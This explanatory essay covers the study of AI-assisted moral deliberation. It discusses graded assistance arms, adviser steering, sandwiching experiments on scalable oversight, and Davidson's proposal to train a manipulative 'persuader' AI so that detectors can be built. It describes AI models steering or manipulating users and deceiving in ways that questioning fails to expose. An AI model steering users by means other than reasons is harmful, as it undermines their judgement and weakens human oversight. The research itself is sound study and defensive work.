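# Graded levels of AI assistance as comparison conditions for deliberation

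## Comparing AI-assisted deliberation with more than one control group

AI-assisted deliberation means thinking through a moral or political question with the help of an AI adviser, usually a chatbot built on a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to write replies in ordinary language). Researchers study it with experiments that compare what people conclude with an adviser to what similar people conclude without one. A single comparison of this kind can show whether the adviser changes conclusions, but it shows much less about how. Some researchers therefore use several comparison groups, each with a different kind or amount of help.

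Suppose two citizen panels are asked whether doctors should honour a request for assisted death that a patient signed before developing dementia. Both panels read the same briefing and discuss the question for a day, but only one can consult an AI adviser, which it may do at any time. In this invented example, 48 per cent of the panel without AI say yes at the end, compared with 68 per cent of the panel with it. The adviser may have informed people or merely persuaded them, and the two percentages are consistent with either explanation.

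Experimenters call each condition in such a comparison an arm. The control is the arm that serves as the baseline, here the panel without AI. Experimenters assign people to arms at random, which, with enough people, makes the arms alike on average in age, politics, religion and everything else, including traits that nobody thought to measure. If the arms then differ at the end by more than chance can explain, the difference must come from what they received. Randomisation can therefore establish that the adviser as a whole affected people, but this comparison can't show which part of the adviser did so.

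### What the single contrast bundles together

The panel with the adviser differed from the other panel in at least six respects:

- It had access to facts that the briefing left out.
- Its members had something to talk to, and putting a view into words can change it whoever is listening.
- It met better arguments than its members would have found by themselves.
- It had a machine's verdict to trust, and some people will adopt a verdict because of where it comes from.
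- It could do less work, since the adviser would summarise, compare and draft.
- The adviser may have steered it, that is, pushed it towards the adviser's own lean by means other than good reasons.

Experimenters can separate some of these by choosing a different control. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of talking to an AI from the effect of talking to anyone. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Before deciding, one group discussed the choice in a live text chat with ChatGPT, one discussed it with another participant, and one had no discussion. ChatGPT wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, against 64.5 for the human advisers, and more often offered facts and reasons. Participants rated it nearly one standard deviation more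 trustworthy than the human advisers. Yet average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after none, differences that chance could easily produce.

More facts and more trust did not measurably change what people did. This result calls for some caution because the statistical evidence for "no difference" between AI advice and no advice was weak, the AI chats lasted about four minutes, and people were dividing their own money rather than forming a view on a public question. The arms also differed slightly, because people with an adviser named a provisional sum before the chat, while those without one went straight to the final decision.

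Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, studied a case closer to that of the panels. They put 1,173 Americans into 391 three-person groups to discuss policies such as work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Before the discussion, each participant spent seven minutes talking to a chatbot instructed to stay neutral and ask reflective questions, writing answers to similar questions alone, or watching an irrelevant video. By the end of the seven minutes, 30.1 per cent of those who used the chatbot had changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23.0 per cent of those who wrote answers and 17.4 per cent of those who watched the video.

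If the video arm had been the only control, the whole gap of 12.7 percentage points would have looked like an effect of the AI. The writing arm suggests that 5.6 of those points came from sitting down to reflect, which needs no AI. That leaves 7.1 points for whatever the chatbot added. The basic argument for having more than one control group is that it makes this subtraction possible.

A control group can also use AI. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) measured how chatbots shift views on policy, and its control participants chatted with the same models about travel. This control separates the effect of discussing the issue from the effect of using a chatbot, but it could not show how the same people would have fared with a search engine.

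Reduced effort is harder to isolate. Li and colleagues cite research that links reliance on AI to "cognitive offloading", in which people hand over the reasoning along with the task. To avoid this, they built their chatbot to ask questions instead of giving answers, and they say their results do not carry over to standard commercial chatbots, which answer questions.

### The four assistance levels

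This design has four arms, ordered from least to most help. The table lists what participants can use in each arm and what that arm adds to the previous one.

| Assistance level | What participants can use | What the step adds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (the AI-free arm) | The briefing, their own knowledge and each other | The baseline |
| Search only | The same, plus web search without AI-written answers or summaries | Facts and published arguments, which people must find, read and judge for themselves |
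| Weaker model | The same, plus conversation with an older, smaller or otherwise less capable model | Replies that fit the person's own question, ready-made arguments, less work, a machine to trust, and any lean the model has |
| Frontier adviser | The same, with one of the most capable models of the day in place of the weaker one | Greater capability: ideally fewer mistakes, stronger arguments and a better grasp of what the person means |

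Going from no assistance to search, or from search to a chatbot, changes the kind of help people get. Someone with a search engine has to choose among pages that disagree, while someone with a chatbot receives a composed answer and can argue with it. Going from a weaker model to a frontier one can change only the model's capability, because the chat window, instructions and time limit can all stay the same.

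That last step is meant to detect capability-dependent steering, meaning steering whose strength or direction changes as advisers improve. Neither of the other steps could detect it. However, that step also varies more than capability, because models differ in post-training, the later training that shapes how a model behaves in conversation. According to *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on a study of 77,000 people published by the research organisation FAR.AI, persuasive power rose with model size, but certain post-training methods could also raise it in small models. A less capable model may therefore still be very persuasive.

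Suppose the dementia question went to four panels and the share saying yes came out at 48, 56, 64 and 68 per cent. The gap between the two ends is then the sum of three smaller gaps:

(56 − 48) + (64 − 56) + (68 − 64) = 8 + 8 + 4 = 20 percentage points.

If the search-only panel had instead reached 66 per cent, the result would suggest that people had mostly lacked information. If it had stayed at 48, the information people could find for themselves would seem a poor explanation, and the conversation would seem a more likely one. Both interpretations would need further support, because misleading web pages can influence a search-only arm too, and a chatbot may report a decisive fact that searchers failed to find. The graded levels also can't separate the effect of having something to talk to from the effect of having a machine to trust, because both are introduced at the third level. Separating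 them requires another arm with a human adviser, as in the donation experiment.

No author seems to have proposed this particular graded set of conditions for moral reflection, which is best understood as a combination of existing experimental practices. *How can LLMs reduce our own biases* (2025), from the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research company, is a precedent for finely graded help. It ordered its arms from no help to maximum help. A control group answered questions unaided, some arms made a chatbot progressively easier to reach (at one level its first answer appeared by default), and another arm used a chatbot already instructed to counteract bias. But the study tested errors of reasoning rather than moral reflection, and every AI arm used the same model, Google's Gemini Flash, so the experiment varied access and instructions but not the model's capability.

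### Steering and legitimate influence

Steering here means moving people's conclusions towards the adviser's lean by something other than reasons and evidence they would endorse on reflection. Suppose a panel member opposes advance requests because she fears that relatives would forge them. If she changes her vote because the adviser describes a system of independent witnesses and she checks that it exists, the influence is legitimate. She has been steered if she changes it because the adviser sounded certain or flattered her. Describing only the cases that went well also counts as steering, even if every statement is true, if she would withdraw her agreement on learning what the adviser had left out.

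*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) draws a closely related distinction between deferring to an adviser and weighing the adviser's reasons. A person defers when she believes something because a source she trusts said it, and weighs reasons when she uses her own judgment, which she can do even if she distrusts the source. A single change of mind can involve both.

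Landes and colleagues looked for deference in two ways. If people defer, they should follow advisers they think well of more than advisers they think poorly of. But participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy and still followed AI advice just as much, and a chatbot that had earlier given poor advice persuaded them as well as one that had given good advice. People who defer should also follow a recommendation without reasons as readily as one with good reasons. Participants did so, although absurd reasons may have weakened the advice. To reconcile these results, Landes and colleagues propose that people defer answer by answer, accepting whatever seems good enough.

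An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), participants judged whether to sacrifice one person to save five in a version of the trolley dilemma. ChatGPT's advice influenced their judgments, and the effect did not differ significantly between advice with reasons and advice without them.

People who receive a bare recommendation may supply the argument themselves, particularly for a dilemma whose main considerations are so easy to see. Judgments could therefore shift equally in both arms even if the reasons influenced the people who received them. Interviews in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), an experiment on how groups and AI models influence moral decisions, show that people within one arm can also be persuaded in different ways. Of two participants who had dealt with an AI that gave its reasoning,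 one said, "He put forward arguments about moral and ethical norms, I agree." The other pointed to the principles built into the system and accepted that it knew more about morality than the participant did.

Writers disagree about where the line falls, even in central cases. Some writers on artificial moral advisers care mainly about outcomes, so they consider deferring to a morally better judge an improvement. Landes and colleagues reject this view for morality, arguing that people who defer do not develop their own understanding. Other philosophers doubt that influencing people through argument is always legitimate, since an argument's force is hard to separate from the power of whoever makes it. The test of reflective endorsement is also problematic, because if people reflect with the help of an adviser suspected of steering them, that steering may produce their endorsement.

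Hewitt and colleagues try to avoid the disagreement by judging the process. They list three worries about AI influence: political bias, a loss of connection with the truth, and the bypassing of people's rational capacities. They then compare the shifts in opinion that chatbots cause with those in deliberative polls, which survey a random sample of citizens before and after balanced reading, small-group discussion and questions to experts. People can accept this standard without agreeing on which way opinion should move, but they must agree that the poll is a fair process. Hewitt and colleagues also concede that a chatbot might produce the same shifts by quite different means.

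Li and colleagues wrote that the early movement in their chatbot arm could be constructive reflection or "undesirable AI steering". They were reassured by the results after the group discussions, when total movement was almost the same with the chatbot, the writing exercise and the video (0.73, 0.76 and 0.79 points on a seven-point scale), and its direction did not differ between arms either. This is reasonable evidence about a chatbot instructed to be neutral, but it would be weaker evidence about an adviser that favours one side, because a group discussion that follows the advice can mask its effect.

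### The long reflection

The distinction matters most where a mistake would be permanent. Some philosophers have proposed a "long reflection", a period in which humanity would work out what it values before taking irreversible steps. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord proposes that humanity first reduce the risk of existential catastrophe and keep it low, then reflect, and only then set about realising its potential. William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), worries about "lock-in", when one set of values becomes fixed for a very long time. If lock-in is unavoidable, he wants the values that prevail to be "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory". Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes that passage and faults him for giving too little weight to individual conscience.

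The proposal has other critics. *Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists a reply by the economist Robin Hanson that calls the proposal a "crazy bad idea", and also records a doubt about dividing the future into two separate stages. Readers can see how AI advisers would be involved without accepting the full proposal, though. Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* quotes an interview in which MacAskill imagined people in that period having "vast intelligence compared to what we have now". If AI supplies a good part of that intelligence, it will also influence their conclusions.

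Finnveden, in *Project ideas*, a list of research proposals on AI and human knowledge, explains why a bad start to deliberation might not correct itself. Ethics has few objective standards for checking answers, so people whose deliberation has gone wrong may no longer recognise that it has. They would approve of their conclusions and of the advisers that led them there. Bentham's Bulldog, a blogger writing as a guest of the research group Forethought, has a very different view of the future and would hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect on moral arguments and revise their values. Even on that view, people first have to decide whether to hand those decisions over, and they may well ask an AI about that.

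Finnveden suggests trying methods for supervising capable AI on controversial questions, where he expects them to work differently than on technical ones. One of these methods is "sandwiching", which tests whether non-experts can get reliable work from a model that knows more than they do. He does not propose the four-level ladder of AI assistance.

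## Sandwiching: people supervising a model that knows more than they do

The sandwiching method that Finnveden recommends comes from research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI when people have to judge work they could not do themselves. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem as "supervising systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". A citizen panel with a frontier adviser is in much the same position, because its members consult the adviser for knowledge they lack, which also makes its mistakes hard for them to spot. Sandwiching experiments put people in this position on questions with known answers, so researchers can check whether someone who changes her mind has moved towards the truth.

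### Cotra's proposal

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed the method in 2021. Her main example was medical advice from GPT-3, then one of the largest language models. GPT-3 had taken in far more medical research than any doctor could read, but also debunked studies and uninformed social media posts. It was trained to continue text, so it might answer a question about a symptom as a random internet user would, even if it could have given a better answer. Cotra asked how people who know less medicine than the model could get its best advice, and how they could tell that they had succeeded.

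Her proposal places the model between two groups of people. Below it are non-experts, who understand what the task is for but lack the skill to do it or to check it. Above it are experts, who can do both. An experiment then runs as follows:

1. Researchers choose a task on which the model could do better than the non-experts but still falls short of the experts.
2. The non-experts try to get reliable work from the model. They may question it, retrain it, divide the task among themselves or use other models as helpers. They may not ask an expert for help or consult anything experts have written, including material that already existed. In the medical example, that rules out both doctors and the medical literature.
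3. They stop when they are convinced that the model now does the task well.
4. The experts look at the result for the first time and compare it with what the model does under their own careful supervision.
5. If the non-experts were convinced too soon, the researchers change the method and start again.

Cotra also suggested having people who can't program supervise a model that writes code, and having people who speak only one language supervise a translation.

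The ban on expert help matters because sandwiching is practice for a time when models surpass every expert and nobody can supply hints. A technique that depends on hints would then be useless. In the experiment, experts check the results at the end, so they can catch a failure before it does any harm. The long-term aim is a technique reliable enough to work on the first attempt without that check.

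One early objection was that people have faced this problem for centuries without solving it, so AI researchers may not solve it soon either. For example, a business owner knows what she wants from a contract but can't judge the drafting, while her lawyer can draft but only partly understands what she wants. An owner who was also a lawyer would usually get a better contract than the two of them together. Supporters of the proposal replied that researchers can try things no client could afford, such as having a very large number of assistants each check one small part of the work. That only helps if the judgement can be divided into small parts, which nobody has shown in general.

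Researchers who took up the idea later set out four conditions for a workable project:

- It needs a final check that everyone trusts, from experts or from an answer key.
- The model must be able to do better than the people supervising it.
- Simple methods must leave room for improvement, mainly because the model fails to apply what it knows. If it lacks the knowledge, better supervision won't help.
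- The researchers need a plausible plan for doing better than the simple methods.

Researchers can meet the second condition by recruiting people without the relevant training or by handicapping capable people, limiting their time or what they may read. One suggested project would let a model read a whole document while each human supervisor saw only a short snippet. Handicaps are easy to arrange and make the final check simple, since someone who has read everything can do it. But they are a less realistic stand-in for the future problem, because a person with too little time could understand the answer if she had longer, while a person facing a much more capable model might not understand it even then.

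### The first experiment

Bowman and colleagues ran the first test of the proposal, using each of these approaches once. Their model had 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was far weaker than today's assistants, so the scores are now of historical interest, but the design is still useful. They simplified the test by letting participants only talk to the model, not retrain it, and by using an answer key in place of the experts.

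The first task used MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions that range from school to professional level, many of which require specialist knowledge. The second used QuALITY, a set of questions about short stories of roughly 5,000 words. Reading a story would normally take 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had five minutes per question, so they had to rely on the model to find the relevant passages.

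Five people worked on each of the two tasks, MMLU and QuALITY. Bowman and colleagues then dropped one person from each group who did so well unaided that the model could do little to help them. The person dropped from MMLU scored 84 per cent, against an average of 57 for the other four, and the person dropped from QuALITY scored 89 per cent, against 49. Each remaining participant answered 100 questions with the model, then a different 100 without the model, a search engine or any other help. Any benefit from practice would therefore have raised the unaided scores and made the model look less useful.

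Participants chose one of four answers, stated how confident they were and then saw the correct answer. The table gives the percentage correct in each condition. A majority vote here combines the four participants' answers, giving more weight to confident answers.

| Condition | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided person | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Unaided people, majority vote | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
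| Model alone, after seeing five solved examples | 61.9 | not tested |
| Model alone, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with model, majority vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, from earlier published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

A person with the model beat the model's best solo result by about 10 points on both MMLU and QuALITY. Individuals beat their unaided scores by 18 points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY. The majority vote on QuALITY improved the most, rising 36 points from 50 to 86.

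The experiment therefore compares people unaided, the model alone, and people with the model. The four assistance levels include the first and third but have no condition in which the adviser answers alone. Without that condition, the QuALITY result would be hard to interpret, because a participant who copied every answer the model gave when asked directly would have scored about 59 per cent, clearly above the unaided 49, while contributing nothing. Assisted participants scored well above the model, so copying everything can't explain their results.

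Their notes and conversations show some of what they did instead. On MMLU they learned to trust the model's facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Several found it best to ask for definitions and specific facts before an answer, so that a wrong answer would not bias them. Some asked about each of the four options as a separate true-or-false question, clearing the conversation each time, to see whether the model's answers were consistent. On QuALITY they asked for a quotation and then looked for it in the story. They found the model less useful on questions of interpretation, where it tended to invent things or rely on very weak evidence.

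Help from the model also made people overconfident, at least on MMLU, where average confidence rose from 54 to 80 per cent while accuracy rose from 57 to 75. When the combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99 per cent, it was right 81 per cent of the time on MMLU and 88 per cent on QuALITY. Bowman and colleagues report that participants sometimes accepted false claims because the claims sounded confident and plausible, and conclude that plain conversation was not reliable enough for high-stakes use. They also regard it as a limitation that participants saw the correct answer after each question. Real supervisors don't get that feedback when deciding whether their method works.

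### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

People who score higher than the model must have contributed something, but it needn't have been supervision. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) examined the length of conversations in transcripts from the 2022 experiment. On MMLU, longer conversations were associated with worse answers, whereas they might have led to better ones if cross-examination had produced the gains. Participants sent an average of 4.52 messages before a correct answer and 5.60 before a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. Each additional message was associated with a drop of about 7 per cent in the odds of answering correctly. Recchia and colleagues found the same pattern in data from a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model.

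They suggest that many participants followed a simple strategy, which was to answer the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise to defer to the model. An invented example shows why this works. Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each. A participant knows the answer to 40 and guesses the other 60, getting 15 of those right by luck, so her unaided score is 55. The model is right 60 per cent of the time on both kinds of question, which gives it 24 of the 40 she knows and 36 of the 60 she doesn't. If she answers her 40 herself and copies the model on the rest, she scores

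40 + 36 = 76.

She has beaten her own score of 55 and the model's score of 60, and all three scores are close to the real MMLU results. But she has not checked any of the model's answers. The model was wrong on 24 of the 60 questions she deferred on, and she submitted all 24 wrong answers.

Her lead over the model can be written more generally. If she knows *K* of the 100 questions and the model is right on a share *m* of them, she scores *K* + *m*(100 − *K*) and the model scores 100*m*. The difference is *K*(1 − *m*), which shrinks as the model improves:

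| Model's accuracy | Model alone | Person with model | Her lead over the model | Mistakes she passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 76 | 16 | 24 |
| 80% | 80 | 88 | 8 | 12 |
| 95% | 95 | 97 | 2 | 3 |

With the best of these models, she scores 42 points more than she would unaided, but 40 of those points are the model's lead over her. She still catches none of its mistakes outside her own knowledge. Three such mistakes may not matter much if they are scattered, but if the model favoured one side on exactly the questions she could not judge, she would adopt its bias in full, and her high overall score would not reveal it.

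The evidence that participants used this strategy is only suggestive. People talk longer about hard questions and get them wrong more often, so correct answers would tend to follow shorter conversations even if everyone questioned the model carefully. Recchia and colleagues claim only that the strategy may explain some of the gain.

In the QuALITY data, however, conversation length had no significant relationship with accuracy. That makes sense, because people who had not read the story had few answers of their own to rely on. They still beat the model by 10 points, most likely because they had the story in front of them. They could ask for a quotation, find it and read the lines around it, which is much closer to real supervision than deferring to the model is. People may therefore be able to supervise a model that knows more than they do, as long as they can trace its claims to something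 they can read and understand.

### Two experiments with harder questions

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, with questions that few participants would be able to answer from memory. The topics were contract law, evidence law, medicine (mostly surgery) and Lojban, an artificial language. Each question had two possible answers, so pure guessing would score 50 per cent.

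The first experiment recruited 192 people online. Each answered four questions, talked freely with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and then answered again. All received advice on questioning the model, based on the tactics from the 2022 study. A random half also read two AI-written arguments before the conversation, one for each answer. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model's direct answer was right on exactly three of the four that each person saw. Its score of 75 per cent was therefore set by the design and does not measure its general ability.

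Participants could have scored 75 per cent by copying the model's direct answers. Those who did not see the arguments scored 69 per cent after talking to the model, significantly worse than the model alone. Those who saw arguments for both sides scored 73 per cent, which did not differ significantly from the model's score.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a fuller account of the experiment, helps to explain why people fell short. Before talking to the model, participants were right 55 per cent of the time overall and 60 per cent of the time on questions where they felt they were doing better than guessing. Answering for yourself when you think you know improves accuracy only if your knowledge is better than the model's, and here it was usually worse.

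By a rough count from the published figures, people using their own judgement lost more correct answers than they gained. Across all participants, the model's direct answer was wrong 192 times and right 576 times. People reached the correct answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was wrong, but ended up wrong or undecided in roughly 100 of the 576 cases where it was right.

In 20 of those 72 successes, the model simply switched to the correct answer during the conversation and argued for it. In 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or did both. The other 12 resulted from slips, prior knowledge, a broken rule or luck. Participants' questioning therefore corrected the model in about a fifth of the cases where its first answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues doubt that this will keep working, because looking for contradictions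 won't expose a model that is consistently wrong or that deceives competently.

Participants who had read arguments for both sides also moved less towards the model's answer and were more accurate when that answer was wrong, a benefit that the overall scores don't show. The researchers had not planned the accuracy comparison, so it needs to be replicated. If the result holds up, showing people both sides may be an easy way to make them less deferential to an adviser.

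The second experiment was larger and gave people a better chance to check the model's answers. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in Britain worked through 48 questions each. For each question, participants first gave a probability for each possible answer. They then read an answer by GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, with its reasoning, and revised their probabilities. The instructions warned that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Finally, participants researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without generative AI, and gave their final probabilities. A random half of them also received a list of questions to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

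GPT-4 was again right on 75 per cent of the questions. Participants were right on 74 per cent without the list and 73 per cent with it, a difference that chance could easily explain. After roughly 16 hours of research each, they were about as accurate as if they had copied all of GPT-4's answers.

Participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose when they read it and rose again after they had done their own research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. One participant who had grown more confident in a wrong answer explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". That is weak evidence, because a layperson with 20 minutes to research a question about surgery could easily miss a problem. Still, confidence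 rose less when GPT-4 was wrong than when it was right, so participants did pick up some signs of error from their research.

The list of questions may have failed because the questions were poor. For the problems GPT-4 had got wrong, experts judged that only 39 per cent of its suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer. In the first wave of 67 participants, those with the list did slightly worse. The difference disappeared in the second wave, where 39 people worked under revised instructions and earned a 15-dollar bonus for each correct answer. But even with the bonus, people still grew more confident in wrong answers.

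Recchia and colleagues also recruited ten people who did the same research without seeing any AI answer, the closest group in this work to a search-only arm. They averaged 73 per cent, the same as the people with AI advice, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main experiment, while another two scored 50 and 58 per cent. GPT-4's answer may have drawn everyone towards its own level, helping the weaker participants and holding back the stronger ones. But Recchia and colleagues did not assign these ten people at random, and with so few of them the average could easily be off by eight or nine points in either direction.

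Recchia and colleagues think the lack of improvement in these experiments is only weak evidence about the prospects of scalable oversight as a whole. They tested two simple aids on two-option questions, with participants whose motivation probably varied. They did not test stronger methods, such as a debate over several rounds between two models, and expert judges might show less confirmation bias. The second experiment was only large enough to detect a gain of about four questions in 48, so it could have missed a smaller one.

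Recchia and colleagues do make a strong case for a harder test. Some earlier studies found that people judge better with debate than with a single AI consultant, but the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so anyone who simply trusted it would do badly. A consultant that gives its own best answer is much harder to beat, and Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test in which human judges had done better with any oversight method than with a frontier model of that kind. They also cite a review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experiments, in which combinations of people and AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to help when the people were better to begin with and to hurt when the AI was. The review found no clear effect either way in its most recent studies, from 2022 and 2023.

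### When models catch up with the experts

Sandwiching only works while experts are still ahead of the model. In 2022 they had a comfortable lead. The best result for the model alone was 66 per cent on MMLU and 67 per cent on QuALITY, against estimates of 90 and 94 per cent for experts. (The expert figure for MMLU was itself partly a guess about what a committee of specialists could achieve.)

Nobody seems to have published a comparable measurement for the models of 2026. The closest is *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a collection of long worked solutions in fields such as medicine, mathematics, science and coding, some with errors marked by experts. It tests whether models released in 2024 and 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, can find the errors. Performance varied enough for the researchers to propose using the weaker models to supervise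 the stronger ones in future experiments. The researchers compare the models with a clinician on the medical questions, but on two of the other sets, the "expert" score for locating errors is the rate at which o3, having seen both the correct and the flawed solution, agreed with the people who wrote the solutions.

To get enough wrong solutions, the researchers selected questions that models were known to fail, asked models to insert errors on purpose, or had experts write flawed solutions by hand. Models have improved a good deal since then, so there are probably fewer tasks on which experts are clearly ahead, though how many fewer is unknown and will differ between fields.

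One response is to look for tasks where people still have an advantage that the model can't easily acquire. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to people who can't program but want a model to build software for them from a plain-language description. They can't check the code and often can't say exactly what they want, but their wishes are still the standard the software has to meet. The researchers measure success by how close these users get to the result an expert supervisor would have achieved.

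Scalable oversight is even less developed in practice than in research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited scenarios, but no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production.

Cotra suggested two checks that might replace expert judgment once models overtake the experts. Researchers could give experts and non-experts the same AI assistance and see whether their results converge, since a good method should make the supervisor's expertise unimportant. They could also compare a model's answers with later events, for instance by checking its predictions of share prices after a year. Both ideas work much less well for moral questions, where people disagree about who the experts are and no later event settles who was right.

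## Deliberative polls as a standard where there is no answer key

A sandwiching experiment needs someone at the end who knows the right answer. The table compares the experiment's roles with their nearest counterparts when citizens deliberate on a moral question with an AI adviser.

| Role in sandwiching | Counterpart in moral deliberation | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts who must get reliable work from the model | The participants | Well, although their own values may be part of what makes an answer right |
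| A model that knows more than they do | The frontier adviser | Well on facts, but nobody has shown that its moral judgement is better |
| Helpers the non-experts may use | Web search or a weaker model | Loosely, because sandwiching bans anything experts have written and the web is full of it |
| Experts or an answer key as the final check | Nobody | Not at all |

The lack of an answer key also undermines the second row. Bowman and colleagues could show how their model compared with the participants because they scored both against a key. Nobody can do that for the question about assisted death and dementia. If a participant moves from no to yes after talking to the adviser, researchers can record the change but can't tell whether her answer has improved. They also can't show that the adviser understood the question better than she did before they talked.

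If moral philosophers served as the experts, the answer key would depend on which ones the researchers invited. They are the obvious candidates because they know the arguments and are practised at finding flaws in them, but they disagree about the conclusions. According to a podcast interview from Forethought, people may also be unable to tell whether an AI is better at philosophy than they are, because it is hard to evaluate philosophy beyond one's own level.

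Another option is to treat the participants themselves as the experts. On some views of ethics, the right answer depends on what people would value after ideal reflection, so a participant who had reflected for long enough would be her own expert. Researchers already do a version of this in sandwiching when they limit a capable person's time and use people without the limit as the check. A deliberative poll could provide a similar check for moral and political questions by giving members of the public more time and better material than usual and treating them as the experts.

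### Dai's objection to Davidson's proposal

The missing key also causes trouble for attempts to protect people against manipulation. In *Let’s use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation* (2023), Tom Davidson, a researcher on risks from advanced AI, proposed training an AI to manipulate people in order to learn how it does so. The work would have four steps:

1. In a secure setting, researchers train a "persuader" to convince people of statements that the researchers already know to be true or false. It may manipulate people if that makes it more convincing.
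2. An "analyser" AI studies the conversations and describes the manipulation techniques in terms people can understand.
3. Researchers train more limited "detector" AIs to recognise those techniques.
4. The detectors warn people when another AI uses one, and researchers use them to train other AIs out of the habit.

Researchers would repeat the process with each new generation of models, so that the detectors would already have been exposed to the techniques a new model might use.

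Davidson calls a technique symmetric if it persuades people of falsehoods almost as well as of truths, and asymmetric if it works much better for truths. He would like AIs to rely on asymmetric techniques, such as deductive reasoning. He also wants detectors to tell people how strongly a technique suggests deception. In his example, an AI is three times as likely to use a certain kind of argument when it is lying. Suppose a listener had put the chance that the AI was lying at 1 in 10, which is odds of 1 to 9. The warning would triple those odds:

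(1 ÷ 9) × 3 = 1 ÷ 3.

Odds of 1 to 3 mean a chance of 1 in 4. But researchers can only get the figure of three by counting how often the argument supports true conclusions and how often it supports false ones, so they need to know which conclusions are true.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI and philosophy, asked in a comment on Davidson's post whether the proposal would work on philosophical topics. He wrote that for these topics we have no list of statements we can be very sure are true or false, and we don't clearly understand which arguments are good and which are manipulation. Some manipulative tactics may work only in philosophy. Training on other subjects would not reveal those tactics, and researchers can't train on philosophy directly without such a list.

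For example, on the dementia question, an adviser could describe the patient as she is now, content and fond of her visitors, or as she was when she signed the request, dreading exactly this life. Both descriptions may be accurate. Opponents of advance requests might regard the first as the most important consideration and the second as an appeal to fear, while supporters might think the opposite. A detector trained on disputes about history or science would have no basis for deciding between these views.

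Finnveden replied that Davidson's proposal looked promising to him in this respect. On questions where we can't check our answers against the world, he expects AIs by default to imitate human reasoning or produce arguments that people like. One of the few plausible ways to do better is to learn which habits of thought work on questions with checkable answers and apply them to the others. He added that such transfer may be the source of all human ability in philosophy, since evolution selected people for practical success and in doing so made them better philosophers than their ape ancestors.

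Dai accepted that this could help, but he thought it equally plausible that philosophical reasoning partly involves a different kind of thinking, which methods borrowed from empirical questions would miss. Neither had evidence to settle the matter. Finnveden is probably right about invented quotations, false claims of consensus and words that change meaning halfway through an argument, because these are faults in any subject. His reply is less convincing for the two descriptions of the patient, where the disagreement is about which considerations should count.

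In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog discusses a more ambitious form of the transfer idea, which he credits to the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would build several highly capable AIs that reason differently. One might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, for example, and another to simple theories. Developers would then trust the philosophical answers of whichever AI did best in mathematics, science and forecasting. Bentham's Bulldog considers this perhaps the most promising plan available, but he accepts an objection much like Dai's, that good reasoning may not be enough in ethics if the right answer also depends on starting with the right intuitions.

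Two other commenters worried that the research could do harm. Roger Dearnaley argued that a list of techniques that reliably deceive people would be useful to criminals and autocrats, and compared the work to experiments that make viruses more dangerous. David Johnston asked whether the research would produce deception technology that nobody would otherwise have developed. Dearnaley also suggested that people may have evolved some resistance to deception by minds near their own level. If so, any very powerful technique would probably require superhuman ability, and results from weaker advisers might give little warning of it.

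### How DeliberationBench uses the polls

Hewitt and colleagues avoid needing a list of true answers by comparing an adviser's influence with that of a process they consider fair. The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling at Stanford in the 1980s to find out what a representative sample of the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue properly. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt base their benchmark on the idea that an AI should affect a user's views much as taking part in a deliberative poll on the same topic would have. They ask readers to assume that opinion changes in the polls come mainly from good influences, such as new information, reflection and discussion.

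They took their standard from four American polls with 2,460 participants in total, and reused 65 of the proposals that those participants had rated.

| Deliberative poll | Year | US participants | Proposals reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| America in One Room (taxes and benefits) | 2019 | 523 | 9 |
| America in One Room: Climate and Energy | 2021 | 962 | 12 |
| America in One Room: Democratic Reform | 2022 | 582 | 8 |
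| Meta Community Forum (how chatbots should behave) | 2023 | 393 | 36 |

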